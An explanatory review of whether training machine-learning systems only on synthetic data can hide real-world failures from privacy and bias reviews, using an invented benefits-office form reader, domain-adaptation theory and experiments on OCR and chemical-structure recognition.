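# Does training only on synthetic data hide deployment failures from governance checks?

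## What synthetic-only training is, and how it could hide a failure

Synthetic data is generated by a program rather than recorded from real people, documents or events. Developers of machine-learning systems use it when real examples are scarce, expensive to label or legally difficult to hold. In synthetic-only training, some developers train a system only on synthetic examples and then use it on real inputs. For example, a program trained only on computer-generated forms might be used to read forms that people filled in by hand. This raises the questions of whether the system makes more mistakes on real inputs than its developers' tests led them to expect, and whether organisations treat the absence of personal records in the training data as a reason to skip the privacy and fairness reviews that might have caught those mistakes.

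*Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics* (Turner, Stoel and de Wolf, 2026) traces synthetic data to 1993, when the statistician Donald Rubin proposed that agencies publish artificial records in place of confidential ones. An agency would fit a statistical model to the real records, then release several artificial data sets drawn from the model. Machine learning later advanced the field, especially in 2014 with generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces artificial examples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Confidentiality is now one of several purposes, and many developers use synthetic data just to get more labelled examples.

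### How developers make it

Rendered data comes from templates, fonts or simulations. *Beyond Human Annotation* (Ying, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple workflow for documents, in which a template fixes the structure of the page, a program fills in the content, and a rendering engine draws the image. Developers have produced invoices, train tickets and ID cards in bulk this way. They can also use software to imitate ink bleed, scanner marks and creased paper. The variety is limited because someone has to think of each kind of flaw before the program can draw it.

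A fitted generator is a model that developers train on real records to produce similar artificial ones. A hospital might fit one to its admissions table and share the output instead of the table. Developers measure the resemblance with fidelity metrics, which compare the artificial data set with the real one. *Synthetic data*, a guidance page from the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, warns that closer resemblance makes the data more useful but also more likely to reveal someone's personal information. One way to extract such information is membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a given person's record was used to train the generator.

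The remaining source is a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, which developers prompt for text or images. Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 practitioners and 10 experts in responsible AI for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*. They found people using such models at nearly every stage of development. Developers do not fit the model to the organisation's own records, but unlike a blank template, it was trained on real material.

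Official definitions differ on how much of this counts as synthetic data. The ICO assumes in its definition that synthetic data is based on real data. GovTech Singapore's *What is Synthetic Data?*, a government primer, excludes data generated from hand-written rules. Turner and colleagues would call a rendered form "dummy" or "simulated" data, depending on how much knowledge of real cases went into it, and would reserve "synthetic" for the output of a model fitted to individual records. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) also includes data built from analysts' knowledge. This broader definition suits document-reading systems best, because rendered pages are a standard way to train them.

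The disagreement has practical consequences for privacy. Turner and colleagues give the example of "dummy data", which one researcher takes to mean arbitrary placeholders that anyone may publish and another takes to mean a carefully built data set full of sensitive information. A privacy assurance that holds for the placeholders can't be relied on for the sensitive data set.

### Training data, test data and the word "only"

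The EU's AI Act distinguishes data by its role, and the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page are close to ordinary engineering usage. Developers use training data to fit the system's learnable parameters, validation data to tune its other settings and notice when it has only memorised its examples, and testing data to independently confirm the expected performance before release. Input data is what the system receives in use.

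A system can use synthetic data in one of these roles and real data in another. A developer may train on rendered forms and test on real ones, an arrangement known as train on synthetic, test on real (TSTR). The developer then needs a real hold-out set, which consists of real, correctly labelled inputs used only for testing. The synthetic-to-real gap is the drop in performance between synthetic test inputs and real ones. A team that has only synthetic test data cannot calculate this gap because it has no score on real inputs.

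The choice of training data affects whether a failure exists, and the choice of test data affects whether anyone sees it. In principle the two choices are independent, and a team that trained on real forms but tested on rendered ones would be just as unable to see failures on real forms. In practice they tend to go together, because the reasons for keeping real records out of training also apply to testing. The EDPS acknowledges that the best way to check synthetic data is to compare it with the original data, which requires access to that data. Practitioners interviewed by Kapania and colleagues also said that evaluation gets fewer resources than training, which makes synthetic data especially attractive for evaluation. Some used the same or similar models to generate both their training and their test data, and one of the experts warned that this hides problems that more varied tests would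 reveal.

A system described as "synthetic-only" has usually still seen real data. Developers usually start from a base model that somebody else has pretrained on large collections of real text or scanned pages without task labels, for instance by training it to predict hidden words. They then fine-tune it, or train it further for the task at hand, and only this last stage is synthetic. *DocDjinn* (2026), which generates documents with vision-language models and a separate model for handwriting, reports experiments of this type with the pretrained models BERT and LayoutLMv3. Synthetic-only training came within about 5 points of real training data on one set of questions about documents and within 2.5 points on another document set, but fell 37 to 45 points behind on a third.

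A base model pretrained on millions of real scans may handle real forms better than its synthetic fine-tuning would suggest. The claim "trained without personal data" may also be true only of the fine-tuning, and the organisation may know very little about the pretraining.

### The checks that might not happen

A governance check is any formal review that a system must pass before or during use. Four matter here, including the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and the bias review. A DPIA is the written risk assessment that EU and UK law require before high-risk processing of personal data. A bias review examines whether a system's errors or decisions fall more heavily on some groups of people.

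A transparency record is a public description of a system. UK public bodies write theirs to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), whose fields cover performance, bias evaluation, sensitive attributes in the data, how representative the data is, and impact assessments. Under its guidance, a tool that transcribes handwritten documents for an archive would probably fall outside the standard, but the same tool might fall within it if a department used it on application forms, because poor performance on some handwriting styles could affect who succeeds.

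Lastly, *Article 10* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets data-quality duties for high-risk systems. Their training, validation and testing data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must be examined for bias.

### An invented benefits office

Suppose a benefits office wants software to read paper claim forms. The office and its figures are invented. Training that software only on synthetic data could hide a failure in the following way.

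1. A supplier renders 100,000 copies of the claim form, with made-up claimants and fonts that imitate handwriting, and fine-tunes a pretrained document model on them. The suspicion is that the model learns the fonts better than it learns handwriting, which is an empirical claim.

2. The supplier holds back 5,000 rendered forms for testing. The character error rate (CER) is the number of character edits needed to correct a transcription, divided by the number of characters in the correct text. It comes out at 0.2 percent, or about one mistake on a form with 400 handwritten characters. Whether such a score predicts anything about real forms is also an empirical matter.

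3. An official completes the project file and writes "no personal data used". This is true of the fine-tuning data. Whether it is an adequate description of the system is a legal question, since every form that the software will read names a real claimant.

4. On the strength of that entry the office carries out no DPIA. It holds no bias review either, because invented claimants have no real age, ethnicity or disability to compare. Whether the office may do this is a question of law. Whether offices actually do it is a question about conduct, and only evidence about real organisations can answer it.

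5. Real forms arrive, in ballpoint, with crossings-out and notes in the margin. The CER is 3 percent on nine forms in ten. On the tenth, where the writer has a tremor or learned to write in another script, it is 20 percent. Both the size of the gap and its uneven spread are empirical claims.

6. Nobody notices. A clerk will catch a garbled surname, but when the software reads a 1 as a 7 in the income box, the result is a perfectly plausible income. The office has no correct transcriptions to compare with, so the errors surface as separate complaints, if they surface at all. This too is empirical, and depends a good deal on the clerks and the appeals process.

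The average error rate on the real forms would be 4.7 percent, which hides how badly the software does on the tenth form. Careful testers therefore divide the inputs into groups called strata, such as handwritten forms or low-quality scans, and score each group separately.

An official could make the entry in step 3 in good faith. The data section of a UK transparency record covers the data used to build the model, and if that data is a folder of rendered forms, the official could truthfully report that it contains no sensitive attributes. In the performance section, the official would still face a question about any bias evaluation, but could easily answer "not applicable".

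The chain is also easy to break, which counts in favour of synthetic-only training. A few hundred real forms with correct transcriptions would probably expose the gap at step 2, even if all the training data was synthetic. The governance half also has a weak point, because restoring the missing review might not reveal the failure. A DPIA assesses risk, and an office could complete one, choose sensible safeguards for storing the scans, and never measure how its software handles shaky handwriting.

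### The case for synthetic data, and the case against its reputation

Supporters' first argument is privacy, and it is very strong for rendered data, because a leak cannot expose a claimant who does not exist. Even with a fitted generator, an organisation that creates artificial records instead of collecting more real ones processes less personal information, and the ICO accepts that this helps meet the legal principle of data minimisation. Synthetic data can also be easier to administer. One practitioner told Kapania and colleagues that real customer feedback has to be deleted after 30 days and is subject to data-protection requests, while the synthetic version "does not have those same encumbrances." The practitioners admitted that the law here is unclear.

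Synthetic data is also easier to label. A rendering program records the correct answer and its exact position on the page as it draws the text, whereas people who transcribe old forms make mistakes and have to be paid for their hours. The savings can be large in other work too. One interviewee, who tested AI systems for harmful behaviour, described cybersecurity experts spending up to forty-five minutes on a single manual test sample.

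Synthetic data also gives developers control over rare cases, an argument that Jacobsen, a critic, describes fairly. Engineers working on self-driving cars found that after training on 30 million examples, over 60 days of continuous driving, their model was still liable to get stuck or hit a parked car on a narrow street. They added synthetic collisions and off-road driving, which they could not sensibly have recorded in real life. Similarly, a form reader's developer can render ten thousand forms with forty-letter surnames instead of waiting years for them to arrive by post. Supporters can also point out that without synthetic tests, developers could sometimes realistically do hardly any testing. Practitioners in the interview study said that evaluating generative AI at scale would be infeasible without artificial data.

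Critics mostly accept these benefits but object to what people infer from them. Jacobsen (2023), in *Machine learning and the politics of synthetic data*, argues that companies present synthetic data as a way to place algorithms "beyond the realm of risk". His evidence includes vendors' slogans. The London company Hazy wrote that "with no real data there is no real risk", and Synthesized advertised "0 risks".

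Jacobsen finds three ideas behind such claims. The first is that enough artificial variety makes a system safe. The second is that data is harmless if it belongs to nobody. For example, a research manager at the biometrics firm Idemia described generated fingerprints that "do not belong to anyone". The third, which is the most relevant to the benefits office, is that risk lies in the training data set, so repairing the data repairs the algorithm. Jacobsen replies that a system's harm depends on its effects on people, and that design choices can introduce bias whatever data is used.

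Jacobsen's argument is persuasive about how people sell synthetic data, but it is weaker evidence of what buyers do. He says he offers no systematic survey of the companies, and a slogan on a vendor's website does not show that any public body cancelled a review because of it. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) makes the related argument that synthetic data can create false confidence about diversity and offer a way around consent.

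A newer version of the criticism concerns privacy. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers have come to treat generating data as proof of privacy. They screened accepted papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2024 and 2025. Of the ICML 2025 papers that used synthetic data, only a small minority backed their privacy language with a formal guarantee or a simulated attack. They screened the papers' wording without judging whether any data set was unsafe, and they covered research papers, not deployed systems. Their argument is also much weaker for a blank form filled with invented names than for a generator fitted to real data.

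Still, Zhao and colleagues accept synthetic data as a practical way to reduce exposure, and would ask for no further justification for that use. When someone offers it as support for a privacy claim, they want a stated threat, a stated scope and some evidence. In the benefits office case, the supplier rendered the forms to reduce exposure, but the official who closed the file because of the words "no personal data used" was relying on them to support a privacy claim.

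## Theory: what a good score on synthetic data can prove

The supplier of the invented benefits office measured an error rate of 0.2 percent on rendered forms, but the rate on real forms was far higher. Such a gap is consistent with statistical theory. When testers draw forms at random from the same pool that the software will later read, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the test error rate is likely to be from the true one, and the limit tightens as the sample grows. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that the inequality no longer provides this limit when the test inputs and the inputs in use come from different sources. A supplier who goes from 5,000 rendered test forms to five million therefore gets a very precise error rate for rendered forms without learning anything more about real ones.

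### How the mix of forms hides errors

In another example with invented figures, an office's software gets 1 percent of typed forms wrong, 6 percent of scanned ones and 40 percent of handwritten ones. Its overall error rate depends on the share of each kind the office receives.

| Kind of form | Error rate | Share of synthetic test | Share of real intake | Share of one group's forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
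| Typed | 1% | 98% | 80% | 50% |
| Scanned | 6% | 2% | 15% | 20% |
| Handwritten | 40% | 0% | 5% | 30% |
| **Overall error** | | **1.1%** | **3.7%** | **13.7%** |

Each overall error rate is a weighted average. For the real intake it is 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 6 + 0.05 × 40, or 3.7 percent. The synthetic test gives 1.1 percent, while a group of claimants who write many of their forms by hand faces an error rate about twelve times as high. The whole discrepancy comes from the mix of forms, because the example assumes, in the synthetic test's favor, that the software reads real typed forms exactly as well as rendered ones.

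If the office knew its real mix, it could correct part of this by counting each scanned test form 7.5 times (15 divided by 2) and each typed one slightly less than once. The typed and scanned forms would then account for 1.7 points of error. But the test contains no handwritten forms, so weighting can't correct for them. The office could conclude only that its overall error rate lies between 1.7 percent, if the software reads handwriting perfectly, and 6.7 percent, if it always fails. For the group, typed and scanned forms also contribute 1.7 points, but the range is 1.7 to 31.7 percent.

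### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what a score on one source of inputs implies about another. Their result covers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a claimant ticked a box, and assumes that the developer chooses a model from some fixed family, such as all networks of a certain design. With synthetic data as the training source, it says that for every model in the family:

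real error ≤ synthetic error + ½ × divergence + λ

The synthetic error is what the developer's own test measures.

Any two models in the family disagree with each other at some rate on synthetic inputs and at some rate on real ones. Half the divergence is the largest difference between those two rates across all pairs of models. If two models agree on every rendered form but give different answers on a tenth of the real ones, half the divergence is at least 10 percentage points. A synthetic test can't show which of the two is right on that tenth.

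The last term, λ (lambda), is the lowest total error, synthetic plus real, that any single model can achieve. It is small when one model could do well on both kinds of data, and large when the same marks call for different answers on each. Suppose the template prints dates with the day first, while many claimants write the month first. Then "03/04" means 3 April on a synthetic form and 4 March on many real ones, and a model deciding whether the claim began in April will be wrong on one or the other.

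The proof compares the developer's model with the best joint model, h*. Whenever the developer's model is wrong on a real form, either h* is also wrong or the two models disagree. So the developer's error rate on real forms is at most h*'s error rate on real forms plus the rate at which the two models disagree on them. That disagreement rate exceeds the rate on synthetic forms by at most half the divergence. The models can disagree on a synthetic form only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates on synthetic forms. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

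In the table, the typed share falls from 98 percent in the test to 80 percent in the real intake, so half the divergence is 18 points if the family of models is flexible enough. The bound then puts the real error at no more than 19.1 percent plus λ, while the true figure is 3.7 percent. For the group, the bound is 49.1 percent plus λ and the true figure is 13.7 percent. Both bounds hold, but they are too loose to reassure a benefits office. Ben-David and colleagues found the same looseness in their experiments on Amazon reviews, where they had too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers. Because the bound is only an upper limit, a large divergence means that the theorem can't rule out failure on real inputs, not that the system does fail.

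Real documents can help fill in the missing terms even without labels, so nobody has to transcribe them. A developer can mix rendered and real documents and train a second classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier does little better than chance, the divergence is probably small. In the review experiments, this estimate correlated well with the accuracy a model lost when trained on one product category and tested on another. However, the guarantee needs an upper limit on the divergence, and a practical classifier gives only a lower limit, because a better one might find differences that it missed.

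A developer can't estimate λ from unlabelled documents, however many there are, because it depends on the correct answers for real inputs. Ben-David and colleagues remark that a developer with enough labelled real data to estimate it would hardly need a model from elsewhere. They treated λ as negligible for product reviews. Reviewers of books and of kitchenware use very different vocabularies, but a single model that gives weight to all words of praise and complaint, whatever the product, would probably do well on both. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), most later bounds have the same three kinds of term. A team with no real documents therefore knows only one of the three.

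### Real inputs that the synthetic data never covers

The handwritten forms in the table are the hardest case, because the synthetic test contains none. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, built their theory around whether the synthetic source produces every kind of real input. They prove that if it does, and produces none of them too rarely, a model learns from synthetic examples at rates comparable to those for real ones. They confirmed this with a toy problem in which synthetic points filled a disc and the real points formed a ring inside it. Small synthetic training sets gave erratic results, which is a reason to make synthetic sets large.

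A good score on synthetic data provably can't rule out failure on real inputs that the synthetic source never produces. A flexible enough family of models contains one that is almost perfect on synthetic inputs and almost as wrong as possible on those real ones. Even unlimited synthetic test data wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model behaves like a good one on synthetic inputs. This can happen even when the synthetic and real sources are extremely close by a standard measure of distance, so using realistic-looking data isn't enough to prevent it.

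Odunlami and colleagues then built such a model. They used four image generators to recreate 10,400 real photographs of big cats and bears from captions, which gave 32,200 synthetic images. They trained a classifier on correctly labelled synthetic images and deliberately mislabelled real ones. Its error rate was at most 0.5 percent on synthetic images and reached 99.25 percent on real ones.

Getting this result took sabotage, and the researchers say ordinary training would almost never produce such a model. They also trained 90 network designs in the normal way, on synthetic images alone. The designs that did better on synthetic images generally did better on real ones too, with a squared correlation of up to 0.92. This is good evidence that a synthetic score can help a developer choose between models. But the correlation doesn't show how much worse the models do on real images. It would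 be perfect even if every model made exactly five times as many errors on real images as on synthetic ones. The researchers also needed labelled real photographs to discover the correlation. They say it is an open question why ordinary networks do so much better than the worst case.

Part of the answer may be that trained networks don't change their answers abruptly. The same paper proves a more useful guarantee for models with a limit on how fast their output can change. When such a model classifies a synthetic example correctly, it gives the same answer for every input in a neighbourhood around that example. For instance, a handwritten 7 that looks enough like a correctly classified rendered 7 is also classified as a 7. The extra error on real inputs is at most the share of them that fall outside every such neighbourhood, but measuring that share again requires real inputs.

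### Learning the renderer instead of the writing

Training can also go wrong without a saboteur. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) defines shortcut learning as relying on simple cues in the training data that don't hold up elsewhere. A renderer produces many such cues. If a font draws every 7 with the same slanted stroke in the exact centre of its box, a network can score almost perfectly by matching that stroke. The supplier's held-back test forms come from the same renderer, so the shortcut works on them too.

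Image generators leave subtler artefacts. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) describes invisible "fingerprints" that researchers can reveal by averaging the frequency patterns of many generated images. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) cites such artefacts as the reason adding more generated images doesn't necessarily improve accuracy.

An artefact can only serve as a shortcut if it helps to predict the answer. A faint texture that appears equally on every rendered page doesn't help a model tell a 1 from a 7. Even an artefact that correlates with the answer may have no effect, as Xin (2026) argues in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, based on an experiment with 700,000 multiple-choice questions. Humans wrote the correct options and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a model could learn to pick whatever sounds human.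 A classifier using only surface statistics, such as the share of rare words, separated the two kinds of option slightly better than chance. Xin then trained one language model on the original questions and another on a version with the stylistic difference removed. The first model relied on the artefact no more than the second did.

The distinction between a detectable artefact and a harmful one is sound, but the experiment only weakly supports it. The signal was faint, and each model had one short training run. The models scored 21 and 23 percent on the questions without the artefact, where random guessing among four options would give 25 percent. Models that have learned so little of the task may not have had time to learn its shortcuts.

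### Losing the rare cases

Fitted generators can also miss rare cases because they learn from a limited sample. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, point out that an event with a probability below 1 in M appears less than once on average in a sample of M records. Suppose a hospital fits a generator to 5,000 records, and one patient in 10,000 has a certain condition. There is a 61 percent chance that the sample contains no such patient, which leaves the generator no example of the condition to learn from. If developers train each new generator on the previous one's output, every round of sampling can lose more rare cases, and only fresh real data can restore them. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse, and it first affects the tails of the distribution, where the improbable cases are.

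The loss can happen in the first round. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) describes how settings that steer a language model towards likelier words can cut off or narrow the tail of the text it generates.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, replied that the warnings went further than the evidence supported. They found eight definitions of collapse across 28 papers. They argue that the catastrophic predictions mostly assume developers delete all their data after each round and train only on the newest output. If real and synthetic data accumulate together, average error doesn't grow without limit. Even small amounts of real data help. Shumailov and colleagues saw only minor degradation when they kept a tenth of the original data. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) presents a theory in which test error first falls and then rises as the share of synthetic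 data grows.

This reply is convincing for the large general-purpose models it concerns, whose developers keep their real data. It is less reassuring for synthetic-only training, where a team replaces all its real records with a fitted generator's output, although it does so once rather than many times. Such a team does not face runaway collapse, but its model may miss rare cases. Even Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some of the tail of the real data, though they say it is unclear how much.

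Checking that the data still contains enough cases of each kind may not reveal the loss either. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained an image generator for six rounds on a mixture of real clothing pictures and its own deliberately perturbed output. At the end, more than a fifth of the generated images still passed as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share.

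Rendered forms do not lose rare cases in this way. The developer can make a crossed-out surname appear as often as they like, but only if somebody thought to include it.

### Domain randomisation

The best theoretical argument for synthetic-only training starts from that control. The developer varies everything so widely that real inputs fall somewhere inside the range, rather than trying to imitate them closely. For a form reader, this might mean hundreds of fonts, random slants and stains, crooked scans and ink of every colour. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, hoped that with enough variety the real world would be "just another variation" to the model. They trained a network to locate simple objects on a table, using crude simulated images with random lighting, camera positions and unrealistic textures. The network could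 then locate objects in real webcam images, in most cases even without pretraining on real photographs.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, turned the idea into a theorem about robots and other systems that act step by step. They treat the simulator as a set of possible environments, one of which is the real one, and train a system with memory on environments picked at random. They then measure how far its total reward in the real environment falls short of the best achievable. This shortfall could be as large as H over a task of H steps. They prove that it grows only in proportion to the cube of log H if the environments are finite in number and clearly distinct, and roughly to the square root of H under weaker conditions. The loss per step is therefore small on long tasks, even without any real training data.

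This result is strong, but it doesn't apply directly to a form reader. The robot can act, watch what happens and work out which environment it is in, whereas a form reader sees each page once and gets no feedback. The guarantee also weakens as the variation widens. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) notes that the guarantee for uniform randomisation loosens slightly faster than the cube of the number of candidate simulators, so ten times as many make it over a thousand times looser. The remedy it studies is to fit the range of variation to real data, which gives up part of the method's appeal.

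A good synthetic score can show how a model will do on real inputs only if those inputs lie inside the range. Chen and colleagues assume outright that they do. Rendered forms can't test this assumption, because it concerns how they relate to real ones. If claimants write their answers across the printed boxes and the program never draws that, the model will still score well on every synthetic test.

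Unlabelled real documents allow a partial check. If a classifier could always tell rendered documents from real ones, that would show that the two don't overlap, and Odunlami and colleagues came close to this even with photorealistic images. But training on synthetic data can still work despite such a result. A classifier could presumably also have told Tobin's garish simulated tables from a real one, and the method worked anyway. The variation probably has to cover the features that the network uses, such as edges and shapes, rather than every pixel. This requirement is weaker but even harder to verify in advance, since nobody chose those features.

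According to *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021), developers seldom know beforehand which variations will work, and usually adjust them after seeing how the system performs in the real world. Tobin and colleagues took 480 webcam pictures and measured where the objects were, so they could report that their network was off by about 1.5 centimetres on real images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 on simulated ones.

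## Experiments on documents: print, scans and handwriting

Researchers have run the same kind of check on documents as Tobin and colleagues ran on webcam pictures, and the results vary widely. On printed Thai, a typical page had an error rate about half a percentage point higher after synthetic training than after real training. On chemical drawings, another model got about 94 percent of synthetic images right and about 23 percent of real ones. The Thai result compares two training sets on the same real test, which shows how much accuracy is lost by training on synthetic data. The chemical figures come from testing one model on both kinds of image, and the gap between them shows how far a synthetic test can overstate accuracy on real images.

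### Chemical drawings

Chemists publish molecules as drawings, with lines for bonds and letters for atoms. Millions of these drawings exist only as images in patents and journals, and a program must convert each one into a line of text before other software can search for the molecule. Guan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition*, fine-tuned an open vision-language model, which takes in images and writes text, on images of molecules generated by drawing software. They counted an answer as correct only if it described the exact molecule, including the arrangement of its atoms in space.

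The model averaged 94.0 percent on four rendered tests and 23.1 percent on four sets of real images. It got 15 percent of journal figures right and 12 percent of the drawings in each of two patent collections. It scored 52 percent on the fourth set, and the researchers could not say why that one was easier.

Rejecting any output that isn't a possible molecule would have missed about two-thirds of the wrong answers on the journal figures, where 72 percent of the outputs were valid molecules but only 15 percent were the right ones. A later version of the model, trained on a mixture that was half real data, got 46 percent of answers right, but nearly four-fifths of its errors were still valid molecules. A format check would also miss the error when the benefits office's software reads a 1 as a 7 and produces a plausible income.

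Adding real training images made the largest difference of anything Guan and colleagues tried. In one series of models, the score on journal figures was 15 percent with no real images in the training set, 37 percent when about a tenth of the images were real, and 46 percent when half were. The training recipes in that series also differed in other ways, so the researchers ran a controlled version with three base models, keeping the training set at about 496,000 images and replacing rendered images with real ones. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, first on clean rendered drawings and then on real ones.

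| Base model | No real training images | 5% real | 70% real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.4 / 23.9 | 76.2 / 52.6 | 68.0 / 67.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 84.4 / 2.7 | 79.4 / 47.6 | 70.6 / 71.2 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 81.6 / 16.1 | 76.2 / 53.9 | 71.8 / 73.4 |

Replacing 5 percent of the images raised the score on real drawings by 29 to 45 points. But 5 percent is about 25,000 labelled images, far more than a developer would need to discover the problem. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between the models mean little.

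The rendered test alone would have badly misled a developer. When trained without real images, the three models ranked in opposite order on the rendered and real tests, and the model that did best on rendered drawings got almost every real drawing wrong. As the share of real images in training grew, scores on the rendered test fell by 10 to 14 points, so the developer would have concluded that the real images were doing harm.

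This fits poorly with the results of Odunlami and colleagues, whose synthetic scores ranked 90 image classifiers quite well, possibly because their synthetic images recreated particular real photographs. But the chemical result is not the only one of its kind. In *Finetuning Vision-Language Models as OCR Systems for Low-Resource Languages*, Chung (2025) fine-tuned vision-language models on 60,000 synthetic images of words in Manchu, a critically endangered language, and compared them with an older kind of network. The older network read 99.8 percent of synthetic words correctly but only 72.5 percent of words in real handwritten documents. The best vision-language model did slightly worse on synthetic words, at 98.3 percent, but far better on real ones, at 93.1 percent.

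Pretraining on real images probably explains much of the newer model's advantage, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. InternVL3-8B was also pretrained and scored 2.7 percent. Scores also depend on which real documents are used for testing. *Combining Synthetic and Real Data for Low-Resource Historical OCR* (2026) reports a lower figure, 87.4 percent, for the best synthetic-trained Manchu model on a separately assembled set of manuscripts and printed sources.

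Better synthetic data might close the gap without any real images. Guan and colleagues tried up to seven million molecules, several drawing programs, heavier simulated damage and a different training method, and mostly saw small or inconsistent effects. But they tested these changes only on rendered drawings, so we can't tell from those trials whether any would help on real documents. One uncontrolled comparison in the paper suggests they might not. A model trained with a single drawing program averaged 66 percent on the rendered tests and 22 percent on the real ones. A later version, trained with several programs and simulated damage, averaged 94 percent and 23 percent.

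In the same paper, DECIMER, an existing program whose developers trained it largely on synthetic images, averaged 62 percent on the same four real sets. The two systems differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but the result is a good reason not to dismiss synthetic drawings, since training on them evidently does not always produce a gap of 71 points.

### Tests with simulated damage and invented forms

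Developers who have no real test pages often make rendered ones harder by adding blur, noise and stains. One of the four rendered tests in the chemical study was made this way, and the model scored 91 percent on it. The program that damaged the test images had also damaged some of the training images, so the model had already trained on that kind of damage. MolScribe, an older program with real patent drawings in its training data, scored only 27 percent on the damaged test but averaged 72 percent on the real sets. The damaged test was therefore a misleading measure of how the two systems would perform on real scans.

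*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) compares simulated and real damage on the same pages. Its benchmark, PureDocBench, has 1,475 computer-generated pages, such as invoices and medical records, each in three versions. The first is the clean rendering, and the second adds simulated ageing, photocopying and bad lighting. For the third, the researchers photographed printouts, photocopies and screens, or passed screenshots through the compression that social media sites use. On average, 58 recent models scored 3.3 points out of 100 lower on the simulated damage than on the clean pages, and 11.6 points lower on the real damage.

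A developer who relied on the simulated version would therefore have seen less than a third of the loss. Some of the difference may be because the real conditions were harsher, since the flaws in the two versions don't match exactly. The ranking of the models also changed. TeleOCR, which led on clean pages, fell from 87 points to 69 on the real captures, while Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from sixth place to first. Most of these models had real pages in their training data, so the result concerns the weakness of simulated tests, not the effects of synthetic-only training.

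The way a page is captured can affect a system's score more than the page's content. For *Real5-OmniDocBench*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) printed 1,355 benchmark pages and captured each one in five ways. One older system scored 85 on flat scans and 38 on photographs taken at an angle. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, a small model from Baidu, where the researchers also work, scored between 92 and 95 on all five. The researchers suggest that varied flaws in its training data may be part of the reason, which would support domain randomisation. Yet the same model scored only 54 on the real captures in PureDocBench, under much the same scoring rules, so a good score on one collection of photographed pages doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

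Tests of form-reading software sometimes contain no real forms. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven systems for the insurer John Hancock on 750 synthetic cheques. After fine-tuning on 3,000 samples, the best open models beat every commercial system, with F1 scores above 0.98. F1 falls when software misses items or reports wrong ones. The commercial systems had not been fine-tuned on those samples, and the test doesn't show how any of the eleven would do on cheques that customers wrote. IBM's benchmark *VAREX* (2026) covers 1,777 government forms, but a program filled them in.

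Privacy law is one reason for such choices. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026) concerns handwritten maternity records that fall under POPIA, South Africa's data-protection law. The researchers first tested a wide range of models on four forms with invented data, which the law did not cover. They used the results to choose models for 49 real forms with the personal details removed. They note that the handwriting was often much neater on the invented forms than on the real ones. A shortlist based on the invented forms could therefore leave out the model that copes best with untidy writing, just as a rendered test would have put the chemical models in the wrong order. With the real forms, the researchers could at least check how well the chosen models worked.

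### Printed pages: the median and the mean

In *How Far Can Synthetic Data Take Thai OCR?*, Pipatanakul (2026) directly compared training on synthetic data with training on real data. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of text into characters. To make each synthetic page, a program erased the text from an existing document and drew known Thai text in the same places, using a range of fonts. Some pages came from public English documents, with the text translated into Thai, and others came from real Thai pages and kept their original wording.

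Pipatanakul fine-tuned copies of one small vision-language model on the different sets, and another copy on the original Thai pages. The tests used 301 other real printed pages and photographs of 200 study-notebook pages, each written by a different person. All figures are character error rates in percent.

| Training pages | Print, median | Print, mean | Handwriting, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 14.47 | 28.62 | 61.59 |
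| Synthetic, from English pages | 5.07 | 16.90 | 43.99 |
| Synthetic, from Thai pages | 1.82 | 16.20 | 36.27 |
| Real Thai print | 1.31 | 9.79 | 36.14 |
| Real Thai print and handwriting | 1.40 | 8.49 | 26.05 |

The synthetic Thai pages were almost as good as real ones by median error rate, at 1.82 percent against 1.31, but much worse by mean error rate, at 16.20 percent against 9.79. The median is the error rate of the middle page when the pages are ranked from best to worst. The mean is the total number of errors on all the pages divided by the total number of characters, so a long page that the model reads badly counts heavily.

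Both are true because the median does not depend on how bad the worst pages are. If a model reads 100 pages of equal length and gets 2 percent of the characters wrong on 85 of them and 95 percent wrong on the other 15, its median error rate is 2 percent and its mean is about 16. If only nine pages had the 95 percent error rate and the rest had 1.3 percent, the median would be 1.3 percent and the mean just under 10. These invented figures are close to the measured ones, although milder failures on more pages could produce similar averages.

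So an office that looked only at the median would see almost no harm from synthetic training, even though the software might have barely read some claimants' forms. Imitating Thai documents more closely didn't help much with those pages either. Moving from the English pages to the Thai ones cut the median by nearly two-thirds but the mean by only 0.7 points.

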